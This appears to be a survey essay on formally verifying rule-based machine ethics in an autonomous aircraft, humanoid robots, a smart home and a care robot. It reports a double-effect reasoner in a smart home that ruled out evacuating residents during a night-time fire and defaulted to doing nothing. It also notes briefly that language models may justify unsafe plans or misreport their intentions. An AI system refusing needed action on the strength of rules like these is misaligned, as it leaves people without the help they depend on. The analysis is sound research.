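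The model checker let the intruder appear or vanish at any point, so it covered every order in which the aircraft might try the plans. There were 54 states, and each property took 21 to 25 seconds to check. In every state, if the chosen plan violated a principle, every plan not yet tried violated one that was at least as serious. Dennis and Fisher later summarised this result by saying that the program violates a principle only because all the other options are worse, but the properties also allow the other options to be equally bad.

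The four published properties are also weaker than the ordering because they can all hold when the aircraft picks the wrong plan. Suppose the left turn has failed and a programming error makes the aircraft pick the emergency landing over the return to base. This choice is wrong because both plans risk hitting an aircraft and the landing has two further violations. The properties would still hold because the rejected plan has a rank-4 violation, which is as serious as any of the landing's violations. Dennis and colleagues state that further properties of the same kind can establish that the program always picks the most ethical plan.

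No property of this kind would reveal a reversed ranking, and the conference paper contains one. In a third emergency, a pilotless aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue straight towards a crewed aircraft. In the text, hitting the crewed aircraft has the worst rank, and the program turns left. In the printed code, the ranks are reversed: hitting the crewed aircraft has rank 1 and damage to the pilotless one has rank 4. This is presumably a slip in the listing. But a program that used those numbers with the ordering above would steer straight at the crewed aircraft, and a model checker would confirm that it had chosen the least bad plan.

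Checks against scenarios with an agreed right answer can catch a mistake like that. Dennis and Fisher describe one for the emergency landing. Each of the four sites is either available or not, which gives only 16 combinations, and the model checker went through them to confirm, for instance, that the aircraft lands on the road only if there is no empty field. A similar check that it lands among people only as a last resort would expose a reversed ranking.

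Dennis and colleagues conclude only that the program chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Its beliefs about the plans come from the planner, and the conference prototype had no general planner. The researchers wrote the plans and their labels by hand for each emergency, so the system had no component for detecting people in the field. If a real planner failed to detect them, the aircraft could land among them and the theorem would still hold. The researchers also assumed that the aircraft is in only one phase of flight at a time. If two phases overlapped, the program might have to compare principles from two lists with no way to determine which is worse to violate.

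### A humanoid robot and Asimov's laws

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues applied the method to a physical robot. They used two NAO robots, which are small walking humanoids, and one stood in for a human. The arena contained a safe object and a dangerous one. Like the rescue robot, the ethical robot simulated the results of its options before acting, but the researchers replaced the weighted score with explicit logical rules. They found a single score hard for people to interpret. It was also hard to model-check, because arbitrary numbers can make the number of states infinite.

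They wrote the rules in a style called beliefs-desires-intentions, which the aircraft program also uses. Beliefs are the program's information about the world, which may be wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. The program also has rules, each consisting of a condition and an action. It repeatedly updates its beliefs, drops any goals it has achieved, finds the first rule whose condition holds and carries out the action. A person can therefore read off which belief led to which action. (The robot's ethical module has no desires, since its job is only to choose between tasks that other parts of the robot propose.)

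About once a second, the robot evaluates two options, walking to one object or the other. If both would let the human get too close to danger, a planning module adds three points at which the robot could step into the human's path. A simulator predicts the outcome of each option, and the ethical module compares the options on the human's distance from danger. Two options tie on a measure when both pass a threshold that counts as good enough. If they tie, the module compares how close each would bring the robot to where the human has ordered it to go. If they tie again, it compares the robot's own distance from danger. Any remaining tie goes to the option with the shorter walk or the longer wait at the interception point, depending on how close the human is to danger.

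This order follows Asimov's three laws. The first protects humans, and the rescue robot's rule also resembled it. The second requires the robot to obey humans unless that conflicts with the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Bremner and colleagues chose the laws because they are simple and well known, but do not consider them a viable code for real machines.

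In one experiment, the human ordered the robot to go to the dangerous object and then walked towards it too. The robot ignored the order and blocked the human's path. Once the human stopped, the robot obeyed and walked to the dangerous object. The researchers report a single representative run of each of their five experiments, so the results cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

For the proof, they expressed the laws as three properties, each comparing the task the robot has chosen with an alternative:

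- The alternative is never safer for the human.
- If the alternative would bring the robot closer to where the human ordered it to go, it is more dangerous for the human.
- If the alternative would be safer for the robot, it is more dangerous for the human or leaves the robot further from where the human ordered it to go.

Asimov's first law forbids a robot from letting a human come to harm, but the version here only compares the robot's options. A robot can therefore satisfy it and still let a human come to harm if no other option was better. "Harm" also means closeness to an object that the researchers designated as dangerous, so the robot could insult or deceive people without affecting whether any of the properties hold.

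The thresholds matter morally as well. In most of the experiments, ending up more than 1.5 metres from the dangerous object counted as good enough. Because the arena was small, the researchers lowered this to 1 metre when testing the preference for a longer wait, and the robot then intercepted the human much closer to the danger. The proof holds for both thresholds, and would hold even for one centimetre, because the model checker starts from the results of the comparisons and doesn't use the distances.

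### Every combination of inputs

The researchers checked the ethical module by itself, like the rescue robot's engine. A program called a "verification environment" supplied it with every possible combination of inputs. Given two tasks, the environment can report that the first is better for the human, that the second is better or that they tie, and it has the same three choices for obedience and for the robot's safety. For walking distance and for waiting time, one task or the other must be better. Finally, the human is either close to danger or not. That makes

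$$3^3 \times 2^2 \times 2 = 216$$

combinations. The module passes through several states as it deals with each one, and the full model had 1,192 states. Each property took between 43 and 52 seconds to check.

With three tasks, there are three pairs to compare instead of one, and the count becomes

$$(3^3 \times 2^2)^3 \times 2 = 2{,}519{,}424$$

so a single extra option multiplies the combinations by more than 11,000. This is state explosion, and the researchers abandoned the search after a week.

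Many of these combinations make no sense. For example, the environment might report that task 1 is safer for the human than task 2, that task 2 is safer than task 3, and that task 3 is safer than task 1. No task then beats all the others, so the module chooses nothing. When the researchers tried to prove that the robot always eventually chooses a task, the model checker soon found a counterexample.

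They therefore built a constrained environment, which leaves out inputs that they believed could not occur. They assumed that every comparison is transitive, meaning that if task 1 beats task 2 and task 2 beats task 3, then task 1 beats task 3. They also assumed that the module's overall preference is transitive and never runs in both directions at once. Even without the assumption about overall preference, this cuts the number of combinations to

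$$19^3 \times 6^2 \times 2 = 493{,}848$$

because only 19 of the 27 ways to compare three tasks are transitive when ties are possible, and 6 of the 8 when they are not. The search now finished. The model had 1,708,076 states, and the three properties took about 64, 73 and 76 hours. The proof that the robot always chooses something took about three days.

The model checker did not test the assumptions, so the researchers have to justify them in other ways. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are not guaranteed to be correct. They offer informal proofs from basic facts about objects in space, and they point to a method for monitoring a robot in use and reacting if an input violates an assumption.

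The assumptions seem to hold for this robot. The simulator gives each task one number for each measure, so the rankings on any one measure cannot form a cycle. Treating everything past a fixed threshold as a tie does not change that, but a slightly different rule would. Suppose the robot treated two tasks as tied whenever the human's distances from danger differed by less than half a metre, and three tasks left the human 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 metres away. The 1.4-metre task would tie with both of the others, but the 1.8-metre task would beat the 1.0-metre one. If the 1.0-metre task ranked above the 1.4-metre one on obedience, and the 1.4-metre task above the 1.8-metre one, every task would lose to another and the robot would choose nothing. A programmer could easily make this change without realising that it invalidates the proof.

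The result for three tasks also doesn't cover all the robot's real decisions. Bremner and colleagues consider three enough because the planning module generates three interception points, but in the rescue experiments the robot had five options, the three points and the two objects. A short deduction covers any number of tasks. The module picks a task only if that task beats every other, and it compares human safety first, so it never picks a task when another is safer for the human. Similar reasoning proves the other two properties. However, the deduction applies to the rules as the researchers wrote them in logic, whereas the model checker worked on a model extracted automatically from the robot's Python code, so it could also catch some programming mistakes.

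Some of the 76 hours was due to the choice of tool. The model checker is built on software that runs Java programs directly, which is slow but makes it possible to check a robot's actual code. The researchers admit that they accepted the slowness without getting this benefit. A faster tool would only postpone the problem, though. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and check the behaviour of language-model agents, reports that exhaustive search becomes intractable as an agent's plans get longer. None of the studies it covers applied model checking to realistic long tasks, such as software repairs that may involve hundreds of actions.

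### Acting for the right reasons

Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can show that a robot in an unpredictable world will always do the right thing, but they argue that "we can show its actions are taken for the right reasons".

Part of this claim is well founded. A rule in the robot's program can fire only if its condition matches the robot's beliefs, so those beliefs help to produce the action. The reasons a language model gives for its action may not have helped to produce it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* points out that a model that generates an unsafe plan can also justify the plan when it reviews its own work.

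The robot also keeps a log of its beliefs, options and comparisons, which its designers call an ethical black box. If the robot stood by while someone walked into danger, an investigator could check the log for the cause. A belief that the person was safe would suggest a fault in the tracking cameras or the simulator. If the robot had instead predicted the danger but found no better option, the investigator would examine the planning module. The proof makes it unlikely that the ethical module had a better option and ignored it.

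It is less clear that the reasons are the *right* ones. People usually excuse someone who acts on a false belief only if the belief was reasonable, as when a lifeguard mistakes a floating log for a swimmer and dives in. The verification environment supplies beliefs without regard to evidence, and the model checker checks only what the module does with them. A robot whose simulator always predicted that everyone was safe would therefore satisfy all three properties without protecting anyone.

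Because Asimov's laws rank obedience above self-preservation, the robot walks into danger whenever someone orders it to, however trivial the purpose, unless this would endanger a human. One of the five experiments demonstrates this. Since Bremner and colleagues give the laws no special status, it would be more accurate to say that the robot acts for the reasons its programmers gave it. That is still worth knowing, and no one can currently prove as much about a large neural network.

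### Ranked principles for training language models

Rolf Drechsler and Christina Plump, of the University of Bremen, want to use a similar ranking in developing language models. Their 2026 proposal, *Formal Raising*, builds on Alan Turing's idea of making a child-like machine and educating it, and on a recent argument that developers should teach a model values from the start of training instead of adding them at the end. The proposal adds a small program that ranks possible actions by the principles they violate. Developers could turn its rankings into training examples or use them to filter the model's actions.

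The program compares actions much as the aircraft compares plans. It starts at the highest priority and counts each action's violations at each level until the counts differ. Suppose an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth would violate the principle against endangering a life, which has priority 100, while lying would violate truthfulness, which has priority 50, so the program ranks lying above telling the truth. Nobody has to write an exception that permits lying to save a life, and the program still records the lie as a violation.

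If two actions have the same violations at every level, the program reports that it cannot decide, so that a person can step in or add a principle. Designers can also make a principle "hard", and the program then rejects any action that violates it as long as some alternative violates no hard principle. In Drechsler and Plump's illustrative list, non-discrimination is hard but protecting life is not. In their example, a discriminatory action would avoid only a minor inconvenience. But the same code would choose an action that endangers lives over a discriminatory one that saves them, which many people would find unacceptable in a medical emergency. They do not present their list as a universal truth, and writing it out at least lets other people find such consequences before a machine acts on them.

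They have built the ranking program and worked through examples, but the training process is still a proposal. They consider it unrealistic to verify the internal workings of a language model with current techniques.

In one of Drechsler and Plump's examples, an assistant advising a user can either use misleading emotional pressure to get the user to make a particular decision, or present the facts, make a recommendation and leave the decision to the user. The program picks the honest recommendation because the emotional pressure may violate the principles of autonomy and non-manipulation. But the program receives only a yes or no for each principle, so someone or something else must first read the conversation and label it as manipulative or not. Drechsler and Plump concede that if this label is wrong, a formally correct decision may still be inappropriate.

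The humanoid robot also depended on labels, but its designers could obtain them by tracking positions with cameras and predicting distances. No instrument measures manipulation, and two people may disagree about whether the same conversation is manipulative. If developers use another language model for the labelling, they will have to estimate its error rate by testing it on conversations that people have already judged.

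## A smart home that refused to evacuate

The aircraft and the humanoid robot compared their options by how bad the results would be. Under some moral theories, how a harm comes about also matters, so a program that applies such a theory needs a description of causes and intentions as well as a ranking of results. Researchers wrote such a program for a smart home that controls its lights and can start an evacuation. In a scenario with a fire at night, the program ruled out evacuating because people needed the lights on to get out and the lights used electricity.

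### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

The theory was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes cause a serious harm as a side effect of doing good, but may not cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that someone may kill an attacker in self-defence if the aim is to stay alive and the force is no more than necessary.

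A standard example compares two bomber pilots. One bombs civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. The other bombs a military target, knowing that just as many civilians nearby will die. Defenders of the doctrine hold that only the second pilot may act, because the civilian deaths he causes do not help him achieve his aim.

Traditional versions of the doctrine of double effect set four conditions. The act itself must be good or neutral, the person must not intend the bad effect, the bad effect must not cause the good one, and the good effect must be important enough to justify the bad one.

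### Five conditions a program can check

In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (2017), Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel turned the doctrine into logical formulas. HERA (short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents") is a software library that can judge the same situation by several moral principles, including the doctrine and the utilitarian principle, which permits only the option with the best total consequences. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues later put HERA inside a belief-based agent program called Juno so that a model checker could search its decisions.

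A designer describes a situation to the double-effect reasoner by listing the possible actions, background facts and possible consequences. Each consequence has a mechanism, a true-or-false equation that gives the circumstances in which it happens. The designer also gives a utility $u$, a number for how good or bad something is, and states which consequences each action is intended to cause.

The reasoner works out causes with a "but-for" test. To find out whether $x$ causes $y$, it checks that both are true, switches $x$ off, and recalculates everything that depends on $x$. If $y$ becomes false, $x$ is a cause of $y$, written $x \leadsto y$. An action is permissible if it meets five conditions:

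1. The action itself is not bad: $u(a) \geq 0$.
2. No intended consequence has a negative utility.
3. At least one intended consequence has a positive utility.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one: there are no $x$ and $y$ such that $x \leadsto y$ and $u(x) < 0 < u(y)$.
5. The utilities of all the consequences add up to more than zero.

### Fire at night

Dennis and Fisher published the evacuation example in 2024, and describe it as a real problem from Juno's development. In simplified form, the mechanisms are:

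$$\begin{aligned}
\text{lights on} &:= \text{turn lights on}\\
\text{people can see} &:= \text{lights on} \lor \text{daylight}\\
\text{people leave} &:= \text{evacuation attempt} \land \text{people can see}\\
\text{people are safe} &:= \text{people leave} \lor \neg\,\text{danger}\\
\text{danger} &:= \text{fire}
\end{aligned}$$

(The 2024 listing omits the last line, but Dennis's slides on the same work, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, include it.) Having the lights on is worth −1, because it uses resources, and people's safety is worth 10. At night the house has four options.

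| Option | Do people get out? | Total utility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights and evacuation | Yes | 9 | Fails condition 4 |
| Evacuation only | No | 0 | Fails condition 5 |
| Lights only | No | −1 | Fails condition 5 |
| Neither | No | 0 | No action to judge |

The first option is obviously right, and its total of 9 easily meets condition 5. For condition 4, the reasoner switches "lights on" to false and recalculates. People can no longer see, so they do not leave, and because there is a fire, they are not safe. The lights are therefore a cause of safety. Because the lights have negative utility and safety has positive utility, the house would be using a bad means to a good end.

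When no action is permissible, Juno does nothing by default. The developers found the problem before anyone depended on the house, but in a real fire this default would have left people in the dark, and they could have died. HERA does not assess the default against the doctrine, which Lindner and colleagues mark as "not applicable" to refraining from action because refraining has no direct consequences in their models. The reasoner therefore never weighs a few lights against leaving people in a fire.

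### Where the fault lay

The four researchers who built Juno could not agree on how to fix this. Dennis and Fisher report the disagreement in the 2024 paper and give the repair they have come to favour, but the fault could lie in at least four places.

Designers could fix this by changing the utilities, but they would have to make the utility of the lights exactly zero during a fire. Condition 4 depends only on which numbers are negative, so it would not help to give safety a utility of a million or to raise the utility of the lights to −0.001. Juno allows such exceptions. In Dennis and colleagues' own smart-home study, leaving the house normally has a small negative utility, which becomes zero if there is a fire. But designers would need to remember every minor negative effect that an escape might involve. In Dennis's slides, leaving the house has a utility of −1, with no exception listed.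 Taken literally, that model would forbid an evacuation even at noon, since leaving is the means to safety. In another Juno example, being awake at night has a utility of −1, which would rule out waking people up to save them.

Dennis and Fisher prefer to change the causal model, and now lean towards treating resource consumption as a further result of the lights being on. "Lights on" then has a utility of 0, and a new consequence, "resources consumed", has −1. If the reasoner switches off "resources consumed", the lights stay on in the model and people still escape. The bad consequence is now a side effect, and condition 4 holds.

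This seems a reasonable description of an electricity bill or carbon emissions, which don't help anyone see. It is less convincing for the electricity itself, because a lamp needs current to shine. If a designer included that dependence in the model, the result would again be a house that does not evacuate.

The same repair could also permit too much. In one of Lindner and colleagues' examples, a care robot falsely tells an elderly man, Mr Smith, that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. His false belief is worth −1 and leads to better health, worth 5, so condition 4 forbids the lie. If a designer made the false belief neutral and added a further consequence, "Mr Smith has been wronged", worth −1, the lie would pass all five conditions. A designer can split almost any bad means into a neutral event and a bad result, and the reasoner cannot check whether the split is legitimate.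 Philosophers face a similar "problem of closeness" when they try to separate a harmful side effect from a harm so close to the means that the person must have intended it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have found no clear solution.

A third possibility is that the five conditions misstate the doctrine. According to the encyclopedia, the doctrine concerns morally grave harms, such as killing. A surgeon may amputate a leg to save a life, and a dentist may cause pain to find out which tooth is damaged, although both use a harm as a means. But in HERA and Juno, any negative number counts as a harm. The designers could restrict condition 4 to grave harms, but would then need to decide which harms are grave. Some traditional wordings are just as strict, though. The version in the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, for example, never allows a bad means to a good end.

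The but-for test also gives odd results. In another of Lindner and colleagues' examples, an overloaded boat will sink and drown all four people aboard unless the crew throw the biggest person into the sea. HERA's version of double effect permits this, even though it forbids the smart home from turning on a light to save its residents. The man would also have died if the boat had sunk, so throwing him overboard does not count as a cause of his death.

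Finally, the doctrine may be wrong. Some critics think that intentions matter when judging how well a person deliberated, but not whether the action was permissible. A utilitarian reasoner would handle the fire correctly, because it would choose the action with the highest total in the table, 9. But its answer is more debatable in an example from *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems* (Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues, 2018), where a house can keep a child quiet by turning on a video game, which is bad for the child. The utilitarian choice is to turn it on, after which the mother watches her favourite television show. Bentzen and colleagues call refraining the correct choice under the doctrine of double effect, because the house would otherwise be using a bad effect to obtain a good one.

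The house refuses for the same reason in both cases, but only its refusal in the fire looks like a malfunction. More is at stake in the fire, and condition 4 takes no account of that. The third diagnosis therefore seems the strongest. Defenders of double effect were arguing about killing, not the cost of lighting, and a formal version that treats the two alike has lost an important distinction. Changing the causal model would get people out of this house, but condition 4 would still take no account of how much is at stake.

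The example also shows that the same utility can have different effects under different moral theories. For a utilitarian reasoner, a utility of −1 only slightly lowers the total, but under double effect it can rule out a rescue. HERA uses one combined model for all its reasoners, so people who approve the numbers with one theory in mind may not realise how the same numbers affect decisions under another. But running several theories on one model can also expose a problem. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a robot could hesitate and ask for help when its principles conflict. This would work badly during a fire, but developers could look for such conflicts beforehand.

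### Finding the means by deletion

A different formalisation of the doctrine has a similar difficulty. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) uses a logic with operators for belief, intention and obligation, and a theorem prover that checks one proposed action at a time. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require the net benefit to exceed a chosen threshold, not just zero. They also want the agent to prefer not to be in the situation, but they left that condition for future work because it is hard to formalise.

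To test whether a bad effect is a means to a good one, the program finds every object the bad effect involves and removes every statement that mentions those objects. If the good effect no longer follows, the bad effect was a means to it. In the first scenario, a runaway trolley is heading for two people, and someone can switch it to a side track where it will kill a third. If the program removes the statements about the third person, the switch still saves the two, so the death is a side effect. In the second scenario, the only way to stop the trolley is to push the third person in front of it. Without the statements about that person, nothing stops the trolley, so the death is a means. The program permits the switch and forbids the push, which matches how most people answer such questions.

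In the smart home, deleting the lights would again leave people unable to see, so this test would forbid the evacuation too. Dennis and Fisher's repair might not help. If a designer wrote the new consequence as "the lights consume resources", the program would still delete the lights and everything that depends on them, because the consequence mentions them. The higher threshold would make no difference either, because it applies to the net benefit, not to the size of the harm used as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition is "far from perfect".

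They also hope to apply the doctrine to systems that other people have built, including neural networks, but they identify a more basic obstacle, which is that an assessor needs access to a system's intentions. Two driverless cars could behave identically, each hitting a dog because it had to hit either the dog or a person. If one of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so, only that car's action violates the doctrine. Asking a system about its intentions works only if it reports them honestly. Juno avoids this problem because its programmers write its goals.

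### Approving the rules

Dennis and Fisher use the smart home to show that explicit rules need verification even when the people affected have read and approved them. Supporters of such rules often say that if the rules match those people's values, the system is correct by construction and needs no further verification. In the smart home, each line seems reasonable. Lights use electricity, people need to see to get out, and it sounds wise not to use bad means to good ends. A resident could agree with every line without noticing that together they forbid an evacuation. Juno's developers missed this too, because they had not fully grasped the conditions they were using.

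The published example has other faults. In the 2024 listing, "lights on" is an intended consequence of turning on the lights, and its utility of −1 breaks condition 2. The only other intended consequence, that people leave the house, has no listed utility, which presumably means zero, so condition 3 fails as well. Moving the −1 to a later effect of the lights would solve the first problem but not the second, and the house would still not evacuate. Dennis and Fisher discuss only condition 4. The full program may not have these faults, since Juno can infer an action's goals from a list of things the system is meant to achieve, such as safety. But the faults are easy to miss, even in a listing of about a dozen lines.

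An experiment with 62 people suggests that such oversights are normal. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked them whether every plan that obeyed a set of formal rules would win the game for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. On average, participants answered correctly in 45% of cases. The correct answer was yes for half of the rule sets, so approving all of them unread would have scored about 50%.

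The participants usually judged valid rules correctly but usually failed to spot rules that could let their team lose. Missing a bad rule is the most worrying error for a sign-off procedure, which exists to catch such rules. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident, and participants overall were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The rules concerned movements in a game, so the 45% may not carry over to moral rules. Still, Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

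### Faithful to the theory and right in the scenario

Dennis and Fisher use the two kinds of check mentioned earlier, one for faithfulness to the moral theory and one for the right answer in agreed scenarios, instead of relying on approval. As an example of the first, Juno's design guarantees that the agent performs only actions its reasoner has judged permissible, apart from doing nothing, and the house that does not evacuate satisfies this guarantee.

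For a scenario check on the smart home, Dennis and colleagues used

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{believes}(\text{fire}) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{attempts}(\text{evacuate})\big)$$

where $\mathbf{F}$ means "eventually". They proved it for a utilitarian agent and for a Kantian one, which vetoes any action that uses a person merely as a means and leaves the utilitarian reasoner to choose from the rest. They report no such proof for double effect. In the 2024 example, the property fails at night but would hold by day (if the listing named safety as an intended consequence), since nobody then needs the lights. A demonstration at noon would have gone well. A model checker covers both cases, along with every other combination of circumstances in the model, and would return the night-time fire as a counterexample.

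Scenario checks require people to agree only on a case such as a fire, not on a whole moral theory. But someone has to think of the case and write the property correctly. The property above requires the agent only to *attempt* an evacuation *eventually*. A house that waited an hour, or announced an evacuation and left the lights off, would satisfy it. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misunderstand this kind of temporal logic, warns that a tool has no safeguard against users misreading their own property, and the tool will apply it anyway.

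Dennis and Fisher also want systems to repeat these checks while in use. A house that learned its residents' priorities over time could test each change against standard scenarios and warn the residents if the results conflicted with ordinary ethics. Other people may also have a say in those scenarios, and different groups may want different answers.

Dyoub and Lisi's care robot went through a similar pair of tests, and its rules passed a structural check but not a comparison with experts. Dyoub and Lisi searched a fuzzy Petri net, a graph in which circles stand for statements such as "the risk is low" and bars stand for rules. A marker in a circle carries the statement's degree of truth, and a rule can fire when all its conditions have markers. Following every possible sequence of firings could have exposed the missing danger mechanism in the smart-home listing, because nothing there supplies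 the danger condition. It would not have found the refusal to evacuate, because that follows from a complete and consistent set of rules.

The Petri net also produced the degrees of support in the two trial inferences. When a rule fires, its conclusion's degree of truth is that of its least certain condition multiplied by a factor for confidence in the rule. In the inference that passed, "high risk" had a degree of support of $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$, just above the 0.7 that the experts wanted. In the inference that failed, Dyoub and Lisi calculated 0.64 for "try again later".

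Their calculation leaves out the confidence factor of the last rule. Including it gives

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.512$$

and the problem goes deeper than one patient. Even if every fact about a patient were completely certain, the two rules would support "try again later" only to degree $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, and the other route to that action, through medium risk, reaches at most 0.56. The experts' reference model contains the same rules with the same factors. The experts had therefore approved a set of rules that could never give the answer they expected.

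## A care robot whose rules came from ethicists, lawyers and users

The smart home's programmers started from a moral theory and later found out what it implied in a fire. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method in which ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users agree on what one particular robot should do in particular situations. Software then searches their rules for faults. The researchers call these SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them.

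The main example is ALMI, a mobile robot with an arm that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. It brings the ingredients for a simple pasta dish and reminds the user of the cooking steps. It also calls emergency support if there is a fire or it finds the user lying on the floor. The developers chose these tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

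### From autonomy to a spoken yes

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out the method for writing the rules. The participants begin with broad principles, such as privacy, autonomy and the avoidance of harm. A robot cannot detect a principle like autonomy directly, so they choose a "proxy" for each principle, something more concrete that the robot can detect or do. The proxy for autonomy can be assent, for example, which a robot with voice recognition can detect. The participants then write a simple rule, look for ways it could violate another principle, and add exceptions until nobody raises a new concern.

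Townsend and colleagues refine a rule for a robot that helps people dress. The rule starts as "when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, the robot opens them", which respects the user's autonomy. They then add two exceptions. If the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed to protect her privacy and explains why. If she is also highly distressed, the robot opens them anyway.

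A proxy leaves out much of the principle it represents, and Townsend and colleagues say their rules capture only certain key features of a principle. In ALMI's rules, assent is either true or false. It is false for someone who understands the risk and would prefer to get up by herself, for someone who has hit her head and doesn't know where she is, and for someone who is unconscious. These are very different cases for a robot whose users have cognitive impairments.

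People can also disagree about which principle a proxy serves. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote rules for a robot in a rehabilitation centre, one of which stops it from sharing a patient's data without her consent. Of the four experts they asked to review the rules, two thought this one protected autonomy, while a third thought it reflected a legal requirement and did nothing to promote autonomy. The researchers agreed with the third and listed the rule under privacy. The label doesn't change the robot's behaviour, but it matters when checking whether the rules cover autonomy well enough.

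### A fall, then a fire

ALMI's rules have the form "when this happens, do that within a certain time, unless some condition holds". Two of them concern emergencies:

- **Fire rule:** when the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- **Fall rule:** when the user is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless she does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

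Each rule looks sensible by itself, but suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off shortly afterwards. Times in the table are in minutes after the fall.

| Alarm sounds at | Fire rule requires a call between | Fall rule forbids a call until | When the robot can obey both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 2 | 4 | Never |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | 4 | Never |
| 2 | 2 and 4 | 4 | Never |
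| 3 | 3 and 5 | 4 | Between 4 and 5 |

If $s$ is the time of the alarm and $c$ the time of the call, the robot needs a $c$ such that

$$s \le c \le s + 2 \quad \text{and} \quad c > 4$$

which exists only if $s$ is greater than 2. The rules therefore clash whenever the alarm sounds within two minutes after the fall. (In their prose, Calinescu and colleagues put both this limit and the length of the ban at three minutes, but the rule itself says four.)

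The rules can also clash if the smoke alarm comes first. A robot that waits a minute before calling about the smoke is still within its time limit. But if the user then falls and refuses help, the robot can no longer obey both rules.

A solver can prove that these constraints are inconsistent, but the proof gives no reason to prefer one rule to the other. Deleting either one removes the contradiction. The formulas omit that a fire can kill the neighbours, and that the user refused help with a fall but said nothing about a fire. The clash arises partly because the rules treat every call for help as the same event. If the robot could call the fire brigade without calling an ambulance, it could obey both rules.

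Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling to one minute, which would always give the robot time to call if the alarm follows the fall. But the shorter ban would also apply when there is no fire, and falls without fires are presumably far more common. A user who refuses help would have one minute, not four, before the robot may call against her wishes. The rules could also still conflict when the alarm comes before the fall. If it sounds a minute and a half before and the robot has not yet called, the robot has half a minute left to call but is banned from calling for a full minute. A robot that always reports smoke immediately would avoid this, but the fire rule does not require it to.

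A short ban has some merit. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) gives the rule language a formal semantics in which the robot tests an exception's condition only once, when the triggering event occurs. If the user refuses help, finds that she can't get up and asks for help a minute later, the original rule still forbids the call for another three minutes.

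An exception for fire would fit the moral problem better, since the user's refusal would still hold on every other occasion. The single test makes such an exception hard to write. If the designers added "unless there is smoke" to the fall rule, it would cover a fall during a fire but not a fire that starts after a fall. Calinescu and colleagues give fire priority elsewhere in the system. They describe "guardrails", programs that block forbidden actions while the robot runs, and let a smoke alarm override the ban there. That priority made shortening the ban unnecessary, but it also means that the robot would follow a policy missing from the rules the tools checked.

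People therefore still choose which rule should yield. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, discuss a similar choice for a care robot whose user refuses her medicine. What the robot should do depends partly on how urgently she needs it. The people involved make the choice, and the robot only carries it out. The researchers do not claim that a choice made this way is morally correct.

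### Four defects in a set of rules

Feng and colleagues built a tool that checks for four kinds of defect. Let $L(R)$ be the set of all possible runs in which the robot obeys every rule in the set $R$.

| Defect | Formal test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | The robot has broken no rule so far, but no continuation is in $L(R)$ | The fall and the fire |
| Redundancy | $L(R \setminus r) \subseteq L(R)$: removing rule $r$ permits nothing new | "Open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request", when other rules already require a signal at once and opening within 20 minutes of the signal |
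| Insufficiency | $L(R) \cap L(b) \neq \emptyset$: the rules permit some bad behaviour $b$ | ALMI without its fall rule, which could ignore a person on the floor |
| Over-restrictiveness | $L(R) \cap L(g) = \emptyset$: the rules rule out some good behaviour $g$ | A robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of calling, so it can never stay with the user for 30 |

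ALMI's fall rule is over-restrictive as well as conflicting. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule forbids the robot from calling for help, even though such emergencies are one of the main reasons for having it. Calinescu and colleagues repair the rule by applying the ban only if the user is responsive and does not assent. The robot then needs a way to tell whether she is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and using a neural network to detect an answer. This removes the logical defect, but makes the user's safety depend on the network's error rate.

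Researchers have two methods for finding such defects. One translates the rules into a language for timed processes and uses a model checker to compare them two at a time. It finds conflicting and redundant pairs, including the fall and fire rules. It cannot detect that the curtain rule in the table is redundant, because that depends on two other rules together. Even if all 741 pairs in a set of 39 rules passed, three rules together could still conflict.

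Feng and colleagues instead translate the whole set of rules into one logical formula. They add a description of the behaviour of interest and use a solver to check whether any run could satisfy both. The solver produces either an example of such a run or a proof that none exists, in which case the tool highlights the parts of the rules used in the proof. This method can detect all four defects, but its search for conflicts is incomplete. It finds cases in which other rules block a required response for the entire time allowed but misses some more indirect conflicts, so a report of no conflicts does not prove that there are none.

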